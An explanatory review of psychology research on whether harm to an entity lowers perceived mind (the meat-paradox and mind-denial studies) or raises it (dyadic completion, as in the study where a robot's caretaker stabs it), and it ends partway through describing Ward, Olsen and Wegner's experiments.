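# Whether harming an entity raises or lowers the mind people see in it

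## Perceived minds and the two conflicting findings

Mind perception means crediting another being with mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans. People do this with friends, pets, newborn babies, God and chatbots. Since nobody can observe another mind directly, people have considerable freedom in how much mind they see. Psychologists have found that moral circumstances, including harm, affect these judgments. When people learn that someone has hurt a being, or is going to kill it, they often change their view of how much it can think and feel. Some experiments have found that they see more mind in it, and others that they see less.

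Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, found that meat-eaters rated the mind of a cow or a sheep lower after reading that the animal would be slaughtered. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, found that readers credited a robot with more capacity for pain when its caretaker stabbed its sensors than when the caretaker looked after it. These results are hard to reconcile, because neither a tendency to play down a victim's mind nor a tendency to see a victim as able to suffer would by itself explain both.

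Both experiments concern perceived mind, meaning the mental capacities that people credit an entity with. Rating studies cannot show whether cows or robots really have those capacities. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, point out that even self-reports and measures of brain activity do not give us access to other minds. They think this is why two people can see very different minds in the same fetus, or in the same patient in a persistent vegetative state (awake but showing no sign of awareness).

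### Experience and agency

Until 2007 most researchers assumed that perceived mind was a single quantity, ranging from none in a rock to the full amount in an adult human. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, tested that assumption with online surveys about thirteen characters: a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, a sociable robot named Kismet, and the respondent. Each survey covered one mental capacity. Respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters, marking on a five-point scale which of the two had more of that capacity. In the pain survey, for instance, respondents judged whether the five-year-old girl or the chimpanzee was more able to feel pain.

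The analysis drew on 2,399 completed surveys, covering eighteen capacities and six personal judgments such as liking. For each capacity the researchers averaged every character's ratings. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which measures rise and fall together, to group the capacities. Two groups came out:

- **Experience** is the part of perceived mind that concerns feeling. It took in hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.
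- **Agency** is the part that concerns doing. It took in self-control, morality, memory, recognizing emotions, planning, communication and thought.

People can see an entity as high in agency but low in experience, or the reverse. Respondents saw God as having much agency and little experience. Kismet's profile was similar but less extreme. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) note in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* that its perceived agency fell between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old, while its perceived experience was about that of a dead person. Babies and animals tend to be seen as low in agency and high in experience.

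The division is less clean than the two lists suggest. Factor analysis gives each capacity a loading on each dimension, a number that shows how closely the two go together, with 1 as the maximum. In the table in Gray, Gray and Wegner's (2007) *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, hunger loads .97 on experience and .15 on agency, and self-control has nearly the opposite pattern. Consciousness, however, loads .71 on experience and .69 on agency, so it could nearly as well have gone on the other list. One dimension alone would have captured 88% of the variation in the ratings, and the second added only 8%. Unsurprisingly, other researchers have proposed models with one, three or five dimensions, though Ladak and colleagues note that the two-dimensional structure has held up in work on robots.

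The best reason for keeping two dimensions comes from the moral questions in the same survey. Respondents' judgments of which character it would pain them more to harm correlated strongly with experience (.85) and only weakly with agency (.26). Their judgments of which character would more deserve punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with agency (.82) and only weakly with experience (.22). These correlations are across only thirteen characters, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between the strong and weak correlations is large.

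Gray and colleagues connected this result to an old distinction in philosophy between moral agents, which can do right or wrong, and moral patients, which others can wrong or help. A puppy is a moral patient but not much of a moral agent, since people protect it from cruelty but do not hold it responsible for chewing a shoe. People tend to treat a corporation as a moral agent but not much of a moral patient.

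Experience matters for being a moral patient because people ordinarily understand most wrongs as making somebody suffer, and something that cannot feel cannot suffer or lose pleasure. Ratings of experience therefore matter morally in a way that ratings of memory or planning mostly do not. Someone who comes to believe that an animal feels little has a reason to worry less about hurting it. So experience is the more important dimension for studying victims, although many experiments also measure agency.

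### How researchers measure perceived mind

Most later studies describe a single entity and have participants rate it on a list of capacities, often on a 7-point scale, instead of comparing characters in pairs. In the robot study, participants rated statements about a robot called George, such as "George can experience fear" (experience) and "George can make plans" (agency), from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Bastian and colleagues had meat-eaters rate how far an animal possessed capacities such as pain, fear and planning, from "definitely does not possess" to "definitely does possess". Ladak and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100 for questions such as "To what extent can this entity exercise self-control?"

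Researchers then average the answers into a score. To find the effect of harm, they compare an entity's score when participants have read about harm to it with its score when they have not. If researchers randomly assign participants to the two versions, a reliable difference between the average scores is an effect of the description.

In this literature, a higher score for perceived mind often reflects a weaker denial that the entity has a mind rather than a belief that it has one. In the robot study, the average pain rating stayed well below the midpoint of the scale in every condition, including those in which the caretaker stabbed the robot. Participants who read about the stabbing were mainly less inclined to pick "strongly disagree".

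Studies also differ in which ratings they combine. Bastian and colleagues found that ratings of an animal's different capacities tended to rise and fall together, so they merged them into one score. Wieringa and colleagues kept the question about pain separate and computed scores for experience, agency and the two combined. In their first experiment, the answers fell into three groups, and the researchers had to set the analysis to produce two. These choices can affect the conclusion. If harm raised the rating for pain and lowered the ratings for joy and pride, a single average could show no change.

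The choice of capacities also matters, because some are easier to deny than others. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, studied how people regard imagined robots that look and think exactly like humans. They first had 98 people rate how tangible various qualities are. Participants rated consciousness, empathy and having a soul as intangible, but not the ability to understand that one is being harmed. The researchers expected people to deny a humanlike robot intangible qualities more readily, since nobody can check whether it has them.

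### Liking, moral concern and behavior

Perceived mind is easy to confuse with other attitudes toward a victim, such as liking, partly because they often go together. In the 2007 survey, people tended to like characters more when they saw more experience and agency in them. But people can also see plenty of mind in someone they dislike. Young and Waytz (2013) argue in *Mind attribution is for morality* that people think hard about their enemies' minds because they need to predict what those enemies will do. So a study showing that participants like a victim less after reading about harm does not show that they see less mind in it.

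Moral concern is closer to perceived mind, but the two can still differ. Ladak and colleagues had 975 Americans rate the mental capacities of 26 entities and measured moral concern separately, partly by asking how wrong it would be to harm each one. Participants rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock, but they rated every AI system, including ChatGPT, above the rock on the questions about moral treatment. Something other than perceived feeling must account for part of that gap.

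The two measures can also respond differently to the same event. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave participants either dried beef or dried nuts to eat, then had them judge a cow. Eating beef lowered the moral status participants granted the cow, but it lowered their ratings of the cow's capacity to suffer only indirectly. A drop in concern alone is therefore weak evidence of a drop in perceived mind.

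Behavior is even less direct evidence of perceived mind. In *Pay Them No Mind*, Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) measured whether participants condemned the abuse of a robot and, separately, whether they tended to humiliate the robot themselves. Both measures should be kept separate from ratings of mind. A person may decline to kick a robot because it is expensive or because others are watching, or may insult a chatbot for fun without having formed any view of what it feels. Experiments that record only what people do to a victim therefore don't show how much mind they see in it.

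### The perceiver's part in the harm

The person doing the rating can stand in different relations to the harm:

- A **perpetrator** does the harm. An executioner is a perpetrator toward the prisoner.
- A **beneficiary** profits from harm that someone else does. Most people who eat beef have never killed a cow, but they get the meat.
- An **observer** only learns of the harm. Someone who reads about a stabbed robot in an online study has done nothing to the robot and gains nothing from the stabbing.

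Young and Waytz make a related distinction between judging other people's conduct from "on high" and dealing with others "on the ground". Observers are on high, and perpetrators are clearly on the ground. Beneficiaries are somewhere in between, since they gain from the harm but don't inflict it themselves.

The same person can be both perpetrator and beneficiary, like a farmer who slaughters animals and sells the meat. In one experiment, De Freitas and colleagues described humanlike robots working in hazardous environments, then measured whether participants thought the robots could comprehend harm. These participants were beneficiaries only in a loose sense, because the robots would spare humans dangerous work, but none of the participants owned such a robot or was about to use one. It is an empirical question whether such a small stake can change what people see in a victim.

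The two experiments differ in at least two ways, either of which could explain why the ratings moved in opposite directions. The meat-eaters had an interest in the cow's slaughter, while the readers had none in the robot's stabbing. The victims also differ in their starting level of mind, which is the mind people credit an entity with before they learn of any harm to it. Most people already think a cow can feel hunger and pain, but few think a robot can. Comparing these two experiments cannot show which difference explains the results.

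How people see the wrongdoer's mind is a separate question, and findings about it don't directly show how people see the victim's. In the three experiments of *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020), participants attributed less mind to harmful robots than to benevolent ones. Gray, Young and Waytz describe evidence that people think villains feel less pain than others do and, more surprisingly, that they think the same of heroes. In the stabbing story, readers also judged the caretaker less kind and helpful in general.

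### Three positions

Researchers have defended three answers about how harm affects the mind people see in a victim. Bastian and colleagues defend mind denial, the view that people see less mind in an entity so that harming it, or profiting from its harm, causes them less cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own values. Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, argue that deliberate harm leads people to see more mind in an entity they had thought mindless. The proposed process is dyadic completion, in which people who see a wrongdoer assume there is also a sufferer, and so attribute a mind to the victim. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that both processes can occur at once in the same person, so that a single act of harm pushes the victim's perceived mind in both directions.

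## The case that harm lowers perceived mind

### The argument from dissonance

The case for mind denial starts from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger introduced in 1957. Festinger proposed that people ease the discomfort of acting against their beliefs by changing either the behavior or the belief. In an early experiment, participants did an extremely tedious task and then, at the researchers' request, told newcomers that it was enjoyable. Some were paid one dollar to say this and others twenty. Jones and Ince (2001), in *The Effects of Cognitive Dissonance on Interpersonal Perception and Reassertion*, recount that participants who got twenty dollars still found the task tedious afterwards, while those who got one dollar now believed it was enjoyable. Festinger argued that twenty dollars was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, and that participants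 who got only one dollar lacked such a reason, so they changed their opinion of the task.

Psychologists later revised the theory. Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, observed that newer versions could explain the discomfort as a threat to self-esteem rather than a dislike of inconsistency. They thought the change was large enough that the result might be a different theory. The newer version applies easily to harm, because most people like to think of themselves as decent and having hurt somebody is evidence against it.

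Bastian and colleagues extend the theory to the minds of victims. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most people don't want to harm beings that have minds, and especially beings that can suffer.
2. They harm such beings anyway, or profit when someone else does.
3. When something draws their attention to this, they feel uncomfortable.
4. Changing their behavior would mean giving up something they want, so they change their view of the victim instead. If it can't feel or understand much, then harming it isn't so bad.

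The last step needs the most defense, because people have other ways to ease the discomfort. Some become vegetarian. Others avoid connecting pork with pigs, tell themselves eating meat is natural and necessary, or decide the inconsistency doesn't matter much. Bastian and colleagues think lowering the victim's perceived mind is particularly useful because people base moral concern on mental capacities. It is also easy, since people don't judge animal minds very accurately and their views depend heavily on what they want to believe.

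The argument is harder to test because people can also deal with their discomfort in other ways. If a study finds no mind denial, its participants may have used one of those instead. But the argument still leads to predictions. People should lower a victim's perceived mind more when something reminds them of the harm, and more when they are committed to the behavior that causes it. People with no stake in the harm should have no reason to lower it. Lowering it should also make people feel better.

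### Perpetrators who thought less of their victims

The first experiments on dissonance and victims involved people hurting other people. In 1960 the psychologists Keith Davis and Edward Jones applied dissonance theory to how people see each other. They reasoned that people who treat someone in a way that doesn't match their private opinion of that person, and who feel free to act differently, will change the opinion to fit the treatment. They also studied whether people would still change their opinion if they had a chance to take the treatment back.

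David Glass published a harsher experiment in 1964. As Jones and Ince describe it, participants gave electric shocks to people they could not see, and Glass measured the participants' attitudes toward these people before and after. The more shocks participants gave, the more negatively they viewed the recipients. Glass concluded that participants avoided seeing themselves as harmful by deciding that the recipients deserved the shocks.

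*Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"* (Lerner and Simmons, 1966) cited both studies as evidence that people who harm someone may devalue the victim, though its own experiment tested people who only watched. Other psychologists accepted the finding but explained it differently. According to the book chapter *The Scapegoating of Stigmatized Victims*, some attributed it to guilt and others to distress over inequity, the discomfort of having treated someone unfairly.

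These experiments support the idea that perpetrators adjust their view of a victim to suit what they have done. However, the experiments measured liking, not perceived mind, and people can excuse harm by devaluing a victim without denying them a mind. A participant who decides that a stranger deserved a painful shock still assumes that the stranger can feel pain.

Dissonance doesn't always make people harsher toward others. Jones and Ince had 79 students write essays against spending on disabled students. Some felt free to refuse, and others had no choice. The students then read another essay, supposedly by a fellow student, and rated how likeable its author was. Those who had written freely, and so should have felt more dissonance, gave about the same ratings as the rest. But the students had not harmed the author they rated, so this result is weak evidence of how people see their victims.

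### The meat paradox

To study mind denial directly, psychologists turned to meat-eating, where people's values often conflict with their behavior. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) noted in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing* that the United States slaughtered nine billion land animals a year for meat, while 39% of American households owned a dog. People care about animals and also enjoy eating them, a conflict that Loughnan and colleagues named the meat paradox.

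Most meat-eaters benefit from harm to animals but do not inflict it themselves, so the evidence about perceived mind comes mainly from beneficiaries. The early studies of perpetrators measured how much they liked their victims, not how much mind they saw in them. The meat experiments did not test whether killing an animal oneself causes at least as much dissonance as buying it in a supermarket, though it is reasonable to expect that it would.

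In an experiment by Loughnan and colleagues, participants who ate dried beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general than those who ate dried nuts. Eating beef affected how much mind they saw in a cow only indirectly, through something else the researchers measured. An indirect effect can appear even when both groups give the cow similar ratings on average, if eating beef changes one attitude and people with that attitude also tend to see less mind in a cow. The experiment is therefore only suggestive evidence that eating meat reduces perceived mind.

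Bastian and colleagues then ran three studies that measured perceived mind in more detail. In the first, 71 Australian psychology students rated 32 animals, from gorillas and dogs to prawns and houseflies, on ten mental capacities. They also reported whether they would eat each animal, how bad they would feel about doing so and how morally wrong it would be. The researchers left out the eight vegetarians and compared the animals' average scores.

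Students were less willing to eat animals in which they saw more mind, with a correlation of -.42. The mind they saw in an animal correlated more strongly with how bad they expected to feel about eating it (.77) and how wrong they thought eating it would be (.80).

These correlations fit the dissonance argument, but causation could also run the other way. People may eat prawns rather than gorillas because they think prawns have less of a mind. A third factor, such as how closely an animal resembles a human, could also explain the correlations. Some of the differences people see between animals' minds are presumably real. Bastian and colleagues accept that animal minds are less complex than human ones, and that ordinary people broadly recognize this.

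They also suggest how both directions could be true. Many meat-eaters feel no dissonance when they eat a steak, perhaps because they settled the conflict long ago. After enough small adjustments, a person may come to see cattle as fairly mindless all the time, and a whole culture may do the same with the animals it eats. Butchers and slaughterhouse workers might be especially settled in this view. This is plausible, but a correlation between average ratings of animals can't confirm it.

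### Repeating the survey of animals

Over a decade later, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues repeated the first two studies in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (2024), a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the method before the researchers collected data. They recruited 1,000 people online from the United States and kept 959 meat-eaters after exclusions. The participants' average age was about 40, compared with 19 in the original survey.

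The repeat of the animal survey closely matched the original. Perceived mind correlated at -.45 with willingness to eat an animal, .80 with feeling bad about eating it and .83 with thinking it wrong to eat it. So the pattern is reliable for these 32 animals, although repeating a correlation doesn't show what causes it.

Jacobs and colleagues also checked whether people who were more willing to eat animals saw less mind in them. They averaged each participant's ratings across animals and found a correlation of only -.06. Most of the original pattern is therefore about which animals people eat and has little to do with who is keen to eat them. If people's appetites strongly affected how much mind they saw in animals, one would expect a larger correlation. However, each participant rated only eight randomly chosen animals, which makes the averages less precise.

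The choice of animals may also matter. In a review that accompanies Chambers (2024), *Confirmatory evidence that the denial of animal minds explains the "meat paradox"*, Florian Lange asked whether the correlation could be an artifact of the list, and whether it would appear with thirty invertebrates. The question was fair because an earlier study by Possidónio and colleagues, which used mostly mammals and birds, had found no link between perceived mind and edibility. Jacobs and colleagues conceded that the result does not generalize to every set of animals, but defended the list, noting that it covers many animal groups and includes 13 of the 20 animals mentioned most often in English-language books.

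### Reading about slaughter

The second study by Bastian and colleagues tested experimentally whether information about slaughter changes how much mind people see in an animal. In it, 66 meat-eating students each rated a cow and a sheep on fifteen capacities, including pain, joy and planning. They first read that one of the animals would move to other paddocks and spend most of its time eating grass. After an unrelated task of about five minutes, they read that the other animal would go to an abattoir, where people would kill and butcher it for supermarkets. Each animal's picture showed only the animal surrounded by grass.

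On the 7-point scale, students rated the grazing animal 4.30 on average and the animal bound for slaughter 4.08, a statistically reliable difference (p = .002). The researchers varied whether the cow or the sheep was bound for slaughter, so a general belief that cows have more mind than sheep could not explain the difference.

But the design has a weakness, because every student rated both animals and the grazing one always came first. Reading two contrasting descriptions may lead people to give contrasting answers, or to guess what the researchers expect. Ratings might also fall the second time for an unrelated reason, such as boredom.

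Bastian and colleagues partially answered this by running the same procedure with a separate group of 57 vegetarian students. The vegetarians rated the grazing animal 5.06 and the animal bound for slaughter 5.07. If the order or the contrast alone had lowered the second rating, the vegetarians' second rating should have dropped too. Their result also fits the dissonance argument, since people who don't eat meat have no need to justify eating it.

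But the vegetarians were older, and the researchers recruited them near a vegetarian restaurant. Bastian and colleagues acknowledged that these differences make direct comparison difficult. Other comparisons of vegetarians and meat-eaters have given mixed results. Bratanova and colleagues cite a study in which meat-eaters attributed more limited mental and emotional lives to food animals than vegetarians did. Ben De Groeve, another reviewer whose comments appear with Chambers, pointed to later work that found both groups underestimated animal minds to about the same degree.

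Jacobs and colleagues repeated this experiment with their 959 meat-eaters. They kept the fixed order and left out the unrelated task, so participants rated the two animals almost back to back. The average rating was 4.81 for the grazing animal and 4.66 for the animal bound for slaughter. Jacobs and colleagues reported an effect of d = 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37), compared with 0.40 in the original.

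They had expected that removing the task would make people more aware of inconsistencies in their answers, so they interpreted the result as a sign that the urge to deny mind is strong or that such tasks are irrelevant. But the effect may also come partly from contrast between the two descriptions, in which case putting them closer together could strengthen it.

Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, dealt with the order problem more directly. In their first study, 311 American meat-eaters picked a meat dish to cook in the coming week, a task meant to bring their own meat-eating to mind. They then rated a cow or a pig shown in two versions, one standing in a field with other animals and the other going through slaughter for human consumption. Some participants saw the field version first, and others saw the slaughter version first. Ratings were lower for the slaughter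 version (4.64 against 4.84), and the order made no significant difference. The lack of a significant order effect is good evidence against a simple drift from the first rating to the second, but weaker evidence against contrast, because every participant rated both versions.

In a second study with 232 meat-eaters, everyone saw the unharmed animal first. One group then saw a picture of slaughter, and their average rating of the animal's mind fell from 4.94 to 4.76. The other group saw the same peaceful picture again but read that the animal was about to die for meat, and their average hardly changed (from 5.01 to 4.97). This was surprising, since the condition that changed only the text was closer to the original experiment.

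Tan and colleagues suggest that a reminder may need to be vivid. The evidence for this is thin, because the two groups' changes did not differ significantly and Jacobs and colleagues found an effect with text alone. Tan and colleagues also asked participants this time to rate "cows" or "pigs" in general instead of the particular animal. It may be harder to change one's mind about a whole species after reading about a single member.

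The table compares these experiments. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Unharmed animal | Animal for slaughter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, meat-eaters | 66 | 4.30 | 4.08 | -0.22 |
| Bastian and colleagues, vegetarians | 57 | 5.06 | 5.07 | +0.01 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 959 | 4.81 | 4.66 | -0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study | 311 | 4.84 | 4.64 | -0.20 |
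| Tan and colleagues, second study, picture of slaughter | 117 | 4.94 | 4.76 | -0.18 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study, text only | 115 | 5.01 | 4.97 | -0.04 |

Tan and colleagues' first study found an effect about the same size as the one in Jacobs and colleagues' replication, although the reported d of 0.15 looks half as large. d is a difference in averages divided by a standard deviation, a measure of spread, and researchers can choose which spread to use. The figures of 0.30 and 0.40 use the spread of the differences between each person's two ratings. That spread is fairly small, because someone who rates one animal highly usually rates the other highly too. Tan and colleagues' figure is consistent with using the spread of the ratings themselves. Calculated that way, the effect is about 0.26 in the original study and 0.15 in Jacobs and colleagues' replication.

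The effect is small by either measure. Meat-eaters who read about an animal's slaughter rated its mind slightly lower. The average rating still stayed above the midpoint of the scale in all of these experiments, so the term "mind denial" can wrongly suggest that people see the animal as mindless.

The dissonance argument also depends on which capacities people deny, and a single average can't show that. If people want to feel better about slaughter, they should mainly deny the capacities that make it wrong, such as pain and fear, because denying that a sheep can see or hear would do little to help. An equal drop across all capacities would suggest a more general change in how people regard the animal.

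### Expecting to eat the animal

Reading about slaughter reminds meat-eaters of their own part in the harm, but it also brings up death and presents the animal as a product. Bastian and colleagues designed their third study to isolate participants' own commitment to eating meat, and it remains the most direct test of the dissonance argument.

The researchers told 128 students that the study was about consumer behavior. Before it began, the students rated either a cow or a sheep on eighteen mental capacities, supposedly for a separate pilot study. After about twenty minutes on an unrelated task, they saw a list of foods they might have to eat, several of them meat. Anyone who objected could instead spend fifteen minutes crossing out the letter *e* in a text. The researchers offered this boring alternative so that students who stayed would feel they had freely agreed to eat meat. Eight students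 left, and 120 continued.

All of these students then wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket. Students in the control condition were told that they would be tasting apples, and the others that they would be tasting the meat they were writing about. A bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat stood on the table while they wrote. Afterwards, the experimenter asked them to fill in another pilot questionnaire while he or she fetched plates and cutlery. This time they reported their mood and rated the other animal, so a student who had first rated a sheep and then written about beef now rated a cow.

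Students who expected meat lowered their ratings from 4.31 to 4.03, while those who expected apples barely changed theirs (from 4.40 to 4.38). The difference between the two changes was statistically significant (p = .009).

This result resolves some of the doubts about the earlier experiment. Both groups rated two animals in the same sequence, so order can't explain why only one group's ratings fell. Both groups also wrote about turning animals into food. Bastian and colleagues use this to reject the idea that thinking of an animal's body as something to use is enough to make people see less mind in it. If it were, the students who expected apples should also have lowered their ratings.

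However, the control group raises a problem for the dissonance argument too. These students were meat-eaters who had just agreed to eat meat and then wrote an essay about where it comes from. In the previous experiment, a short reminder of slaughter had lowered meat-eaters' ratings, but here a whole essay had almost no effect. Bastian and colleagues suggest that the students could leave the gruesome parts out of their essays, whereas the earlier participants had read words like "killed" and "butchered". They also suggest that being assigned to eat apples may have given the students a temporary escape from thinking about their own diet. Both explanations are sensible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

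### Whether mind denial makes people feel better

According to the dissonance argument, people deny minds to feel less uncomfortable. The mood questionnaire in the third study was meant to test this. Students about to eat meat reported slightly more negative feelings than students about to eat apples (2.03 against 1.84), but the difference was not significant. Across both groups, students who had lowered their ratings of the animals more also felt less bad, with a correlation of -.19. The researchers also found an indirect effect, in which expecting to eat meat changed students' mood through mind denial, but its confidence interval only just excluded zero.

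Bastian and colleagues did not expect the meat group to feel worse overall. Students could attribute less mind to the animal before they reported their mood, so those who did should already have felt some relief. This reasoning fits the theory, but it means that the lack of a difference between the groups could not have counted against the theory.

The correlation of -.19 is weaker evidence than it might seem. Changes in perceived mind account for about 4% of the variation in mood, and the correlation doesn't show what caused what. Students who weren't much bothered by slaughter to begin with may have given low ratings and felt fine. Or students who were already in a bad mood may have found it easier to imagine that an animal suffers.

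Jacobs and colleagues did not try to replicate this third study, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication since. The closest later test is by Tan and colleagues, who checked only the link with mood. In their first study, people who denied more mind felt somewhat less bad after seeing the slaughter, but the correlation of .14 was not significant. In their second study, they measured mood both before and after the reminder of slaughter, which is a better method because it accounts for people's initial mood. The correlation was .20 and significant (p = .002).

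These results make a weak link between mind denial and feeling better fairly likely, but they don't show whether the denial causes the relief. Neither of Tan and colleagues' studies compared people who expected to eat meat with people who expected to eat something else, so the main result of the third study, that expecting to eat meat lowers an animal's perceived mind, still rests on 120 students at one university.

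### Seeing an animal as food

Bratanova and colleagues proposed that categorization, rather than discomfort, could explain some of these findings. Once people categorize an animal as food, they may think about qualities that matter in food, such as tenderness and flavor, and pay less attention to others, such as the capacity to suffer.

To test this, they needed people who had no reason to feel dissonance. They asked 80 Americans, none of whom had been to Papua New Guinea, to read about a tree kangaroo that lives there. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four versions:

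- One version gave only general facts about the animal.
- In another, tree kangaroos often died when storms knocked them out of trees.
- In another, local people collected and ate the animals that had died in storms.
- In the last, local people hunted and ate them.

Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how much the animal would suffer if someone harmed it. They gave lower ratings when people ate the animal, and it made no significant difference whether people had hunted it or found it dead. An accidental death didn't lower the ratings when nobody ate the animal. Seeing the animal as food lowered its perceived capacity to suffer, which in turn reduced moral concern for it.

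This seriously complicates the experiments on slaughter. Participants who read that an animal will end up in supermarkets learn both that it will die and that it is food, and either could lower their ratings. The large replication has the same ambiguity, so its 959 participants strengthen the evidence for the effect but not for the dissonance explanation.

Categorizing an animal as food does not always lower the mind people see in it. The vegetarians in the original experiment read the same description of the animal as meat and did not lower their ratings. Neither did the students who expected apples, although they had just written an essay about meat production. The tree kangaroo experiment had only about twenty people per version, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of hunting. Participants may also have known little about tree kangaroos beforehand, which could have made their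 views easier to change than their views of cows.

Loughnan and Bastian, two of the three researchers behind this experiment, also worked on the dissonance studies, and they don't treat the explanations as mutually exclusive. Seeing an animal as food should draw attention away from any qualities that don't matter for eating it, including the color of its fur. A wish to avoid discomfort would give people a reason to overlook its suffering in particular. In ordinary life the two usually occur together, since people who eat beef think of cattle as food and have a reason to feel uneasy about eating them.

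### Who denies animals minds

Researchers can't observe dissonance directly, but if it causes mind denial, people who feel the conflict more strongly should deny animals' minds more. That should include people who are very attached to meat, care a lot about animals, or are generally sensitive to conflict and uncertainty. Tan and colleagues measured traits of each kind and tested which ones predicted a larger drop in mind ratings after the reminder of slaughter.

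Their first study gave some evidence that sensitivity to conflict plays a role. People who scored low on openness/intellect, a broad trait that includes curiosity and comfort with uncertainty, denied more mind, as did people whose emotions were more volatile. But the researchers tested more than thirty traits and sub-traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the seven significant results probably arose by chance. Several were also hard to reconcile with the theory. For instance, people who favored dominance over other groups denied more mind, although Tan and colleagues had expected them to care less about animals and so feel less conflict.

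Before the second study, the researchers predicted that people with volatile emotions and people who scored low on intellect, one half of the trait openness/intellect, would again deny more mind. Neither prediction held. Instead, the significant traits were openness, the other half of openness/intellect, and skill at regulating one's emotions. People low in either denied more mind. Tan and colleagues correctly point out that these traits are closely related to the ones in the first study, but this is weaker evidence than finding the same traits in both studies.

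In the second study, people who were strongly committed to eating meat lowered their ratings after the reminder, while people with little commitment hardly changed theirs. The dissonance argument implies this pattern, since giving up meat is a less realistic option for someone who loves it. The same measure of commitment had made no significant difference in the first study.

The findings on concern for animals fit the theory least well. People who don't mind animals suffering have no conflict to resolve, so those who care more should deny animals' minds more strongly. Yet compassion did not predict stronger denial in either study, and in the first study neither did empathy or a sense of solidarity with animals. Tan and colleagues suggest that caring people may stay conflicted, or may resolve the conflict in other ways, such as giving up meat. If some gave up meat, that could hide the effect,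 because people who had already done so were not in the sample.

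## The case that harm raises perceived mind

### Wrongs with two roles

Researchers have found that people who read about a stranger stabbing a robot see more mind in the robot. Unlike meat-eaters thinking about cows, these readers have no reason to play down what the victim can feel. The researchers explain the finding with the theory of dyadic morality, a general account of how people recognize wrongdoing. Gray and colleagues propose that people understand wrongs in terms of a dyad, or pair, of minds, made up of an agent who intends harm and a patient who suffers from it.

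They call this pair a template, a mental picture of the typical case. The word "dog" brings to mind an animal that has fur and barks, although some breeds are hairless and others don't bark. Similarly, they think people picture a typical wrong as deliberate harm to someone who suffers, and use that picture to make sense of less typical wrongs, such as disobedience or cheating. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, later described the patient in the template as "vulnerable".

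In line with the 2007 survey, the agent's role calls for agency and the patient's role calls for experience. Sometimes only one role seems filled, which Gray and colleagues compare to hitting a tennis ball against a wall, a game that feels as if somebody is missing. They argue that people tend to fill the empty role, a process called dyadic completion. Someone who sees suffering may look for an agent to blame, and someone who sees a wrongdoer may look for a patient. By this argument, people should start to see a mind in something they think of as mindless when it is the only candidate for the patient.

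Personality research offers some support for the link between minds and morality. In one survey, people who scored higher on psychopathy, a trait that involves callousness and manipulation, attributed less experience to adults, children and animals, all of which psychopaths are more willing to harm. But this correlation doesn't show that seeing a wrong makes people see a mind, so testing the harm-made mind requires experiments.

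The theory is also more compatible with mind denial than it first appears. Gray and colleagues count the dried beef experiment in its favor, although the experiment affected perceived mind only indirectly. They reason that an act seems wrong only if someone suffers, so people can excuse an act by denying the victim's mind. People with nothing to excuse can accept that the act is wrong, which requires them to see someone as suffering. The same link between wrongness and suffering could therefore explain why harm sometimes lowers perceived mind and sometimes raises it.

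### The robot and its caretaker

The story of the robot George shows how dyadic completion is supposed to work. Wieringa and colleagues, who reused the story, describe George as a complex social robot that can perform several thousand movements and has "surprising emotional capabilities", including detecting and showing happiness, surprise and fear. In one version, its caretaker, Dr. Richardson, frequently re-oils its circuits. In the other, he frequently stabs a scalpel into its sensors because he envies the person who created it.

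A reader of the stabbing version first sees the caretaker doing damage on purpose and out of spite, and judges that he is doing something wrong. The caretaker is the agent and George is the obvious patient, but a patient should be able to suffer, and the reader probably doesn't think robots can. According to the theory, the sense of wrongness is strong and comes quickly, so the reader becomes a little more willing to accept that George feels pain, rather than deciding that the caretaker has only damaged some equipment. The reader may then attribute other capacities to George, since most things that feel pain can also be hungry or afraid. Adrian Ward, the lead researcher, described the intuition as a sense that "someone must be there to receive that wrong".

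The caretaker in this story envies the robot's creator, so a reader could see the creator, rather than George, as the intended victim. Wieringa and colleagues noticed this and rewrote the story for their second experiment, making the caretaker himself the creator. The ambiguity is probably not a serious problem for the original finding, because readers who saw the creator as the victim would have had less need to see pain in George, which should have weakened the effect.

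A reader could also condemn the caretaker without looking for a victim. Kant argued that people who are cruel to animals become hardened toward other people, and someone might object to stabbing a robot for a similar reason. When Wieringa and colleagues used the original text, readers gave the stabbing an average rating of 2.33 on a scale from 1 ("extremely wrong") to 7 ("extremely right"), but they tended to disagree that George could feel pain. So people can condemn an act quite firmly while only slightly changing their view of its victim.

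### Four experiments on seemingly mindless victims

In *The Harm-Made Mind*, Ward, Olsen and Wegner reported four experiments with victims that people usually see as having little or no mind. There were three kinds of victim:

- **A patient in a persistent vegetative state.** A nurse deliberately unplugged the patient's food supply, or did her job satisfactorily.
- **The robot George.** The caretaker stabbed its sensors or looked after it.
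- **A corpse.** A mortician violated the body in the harmful version, according to the news site Live Science.

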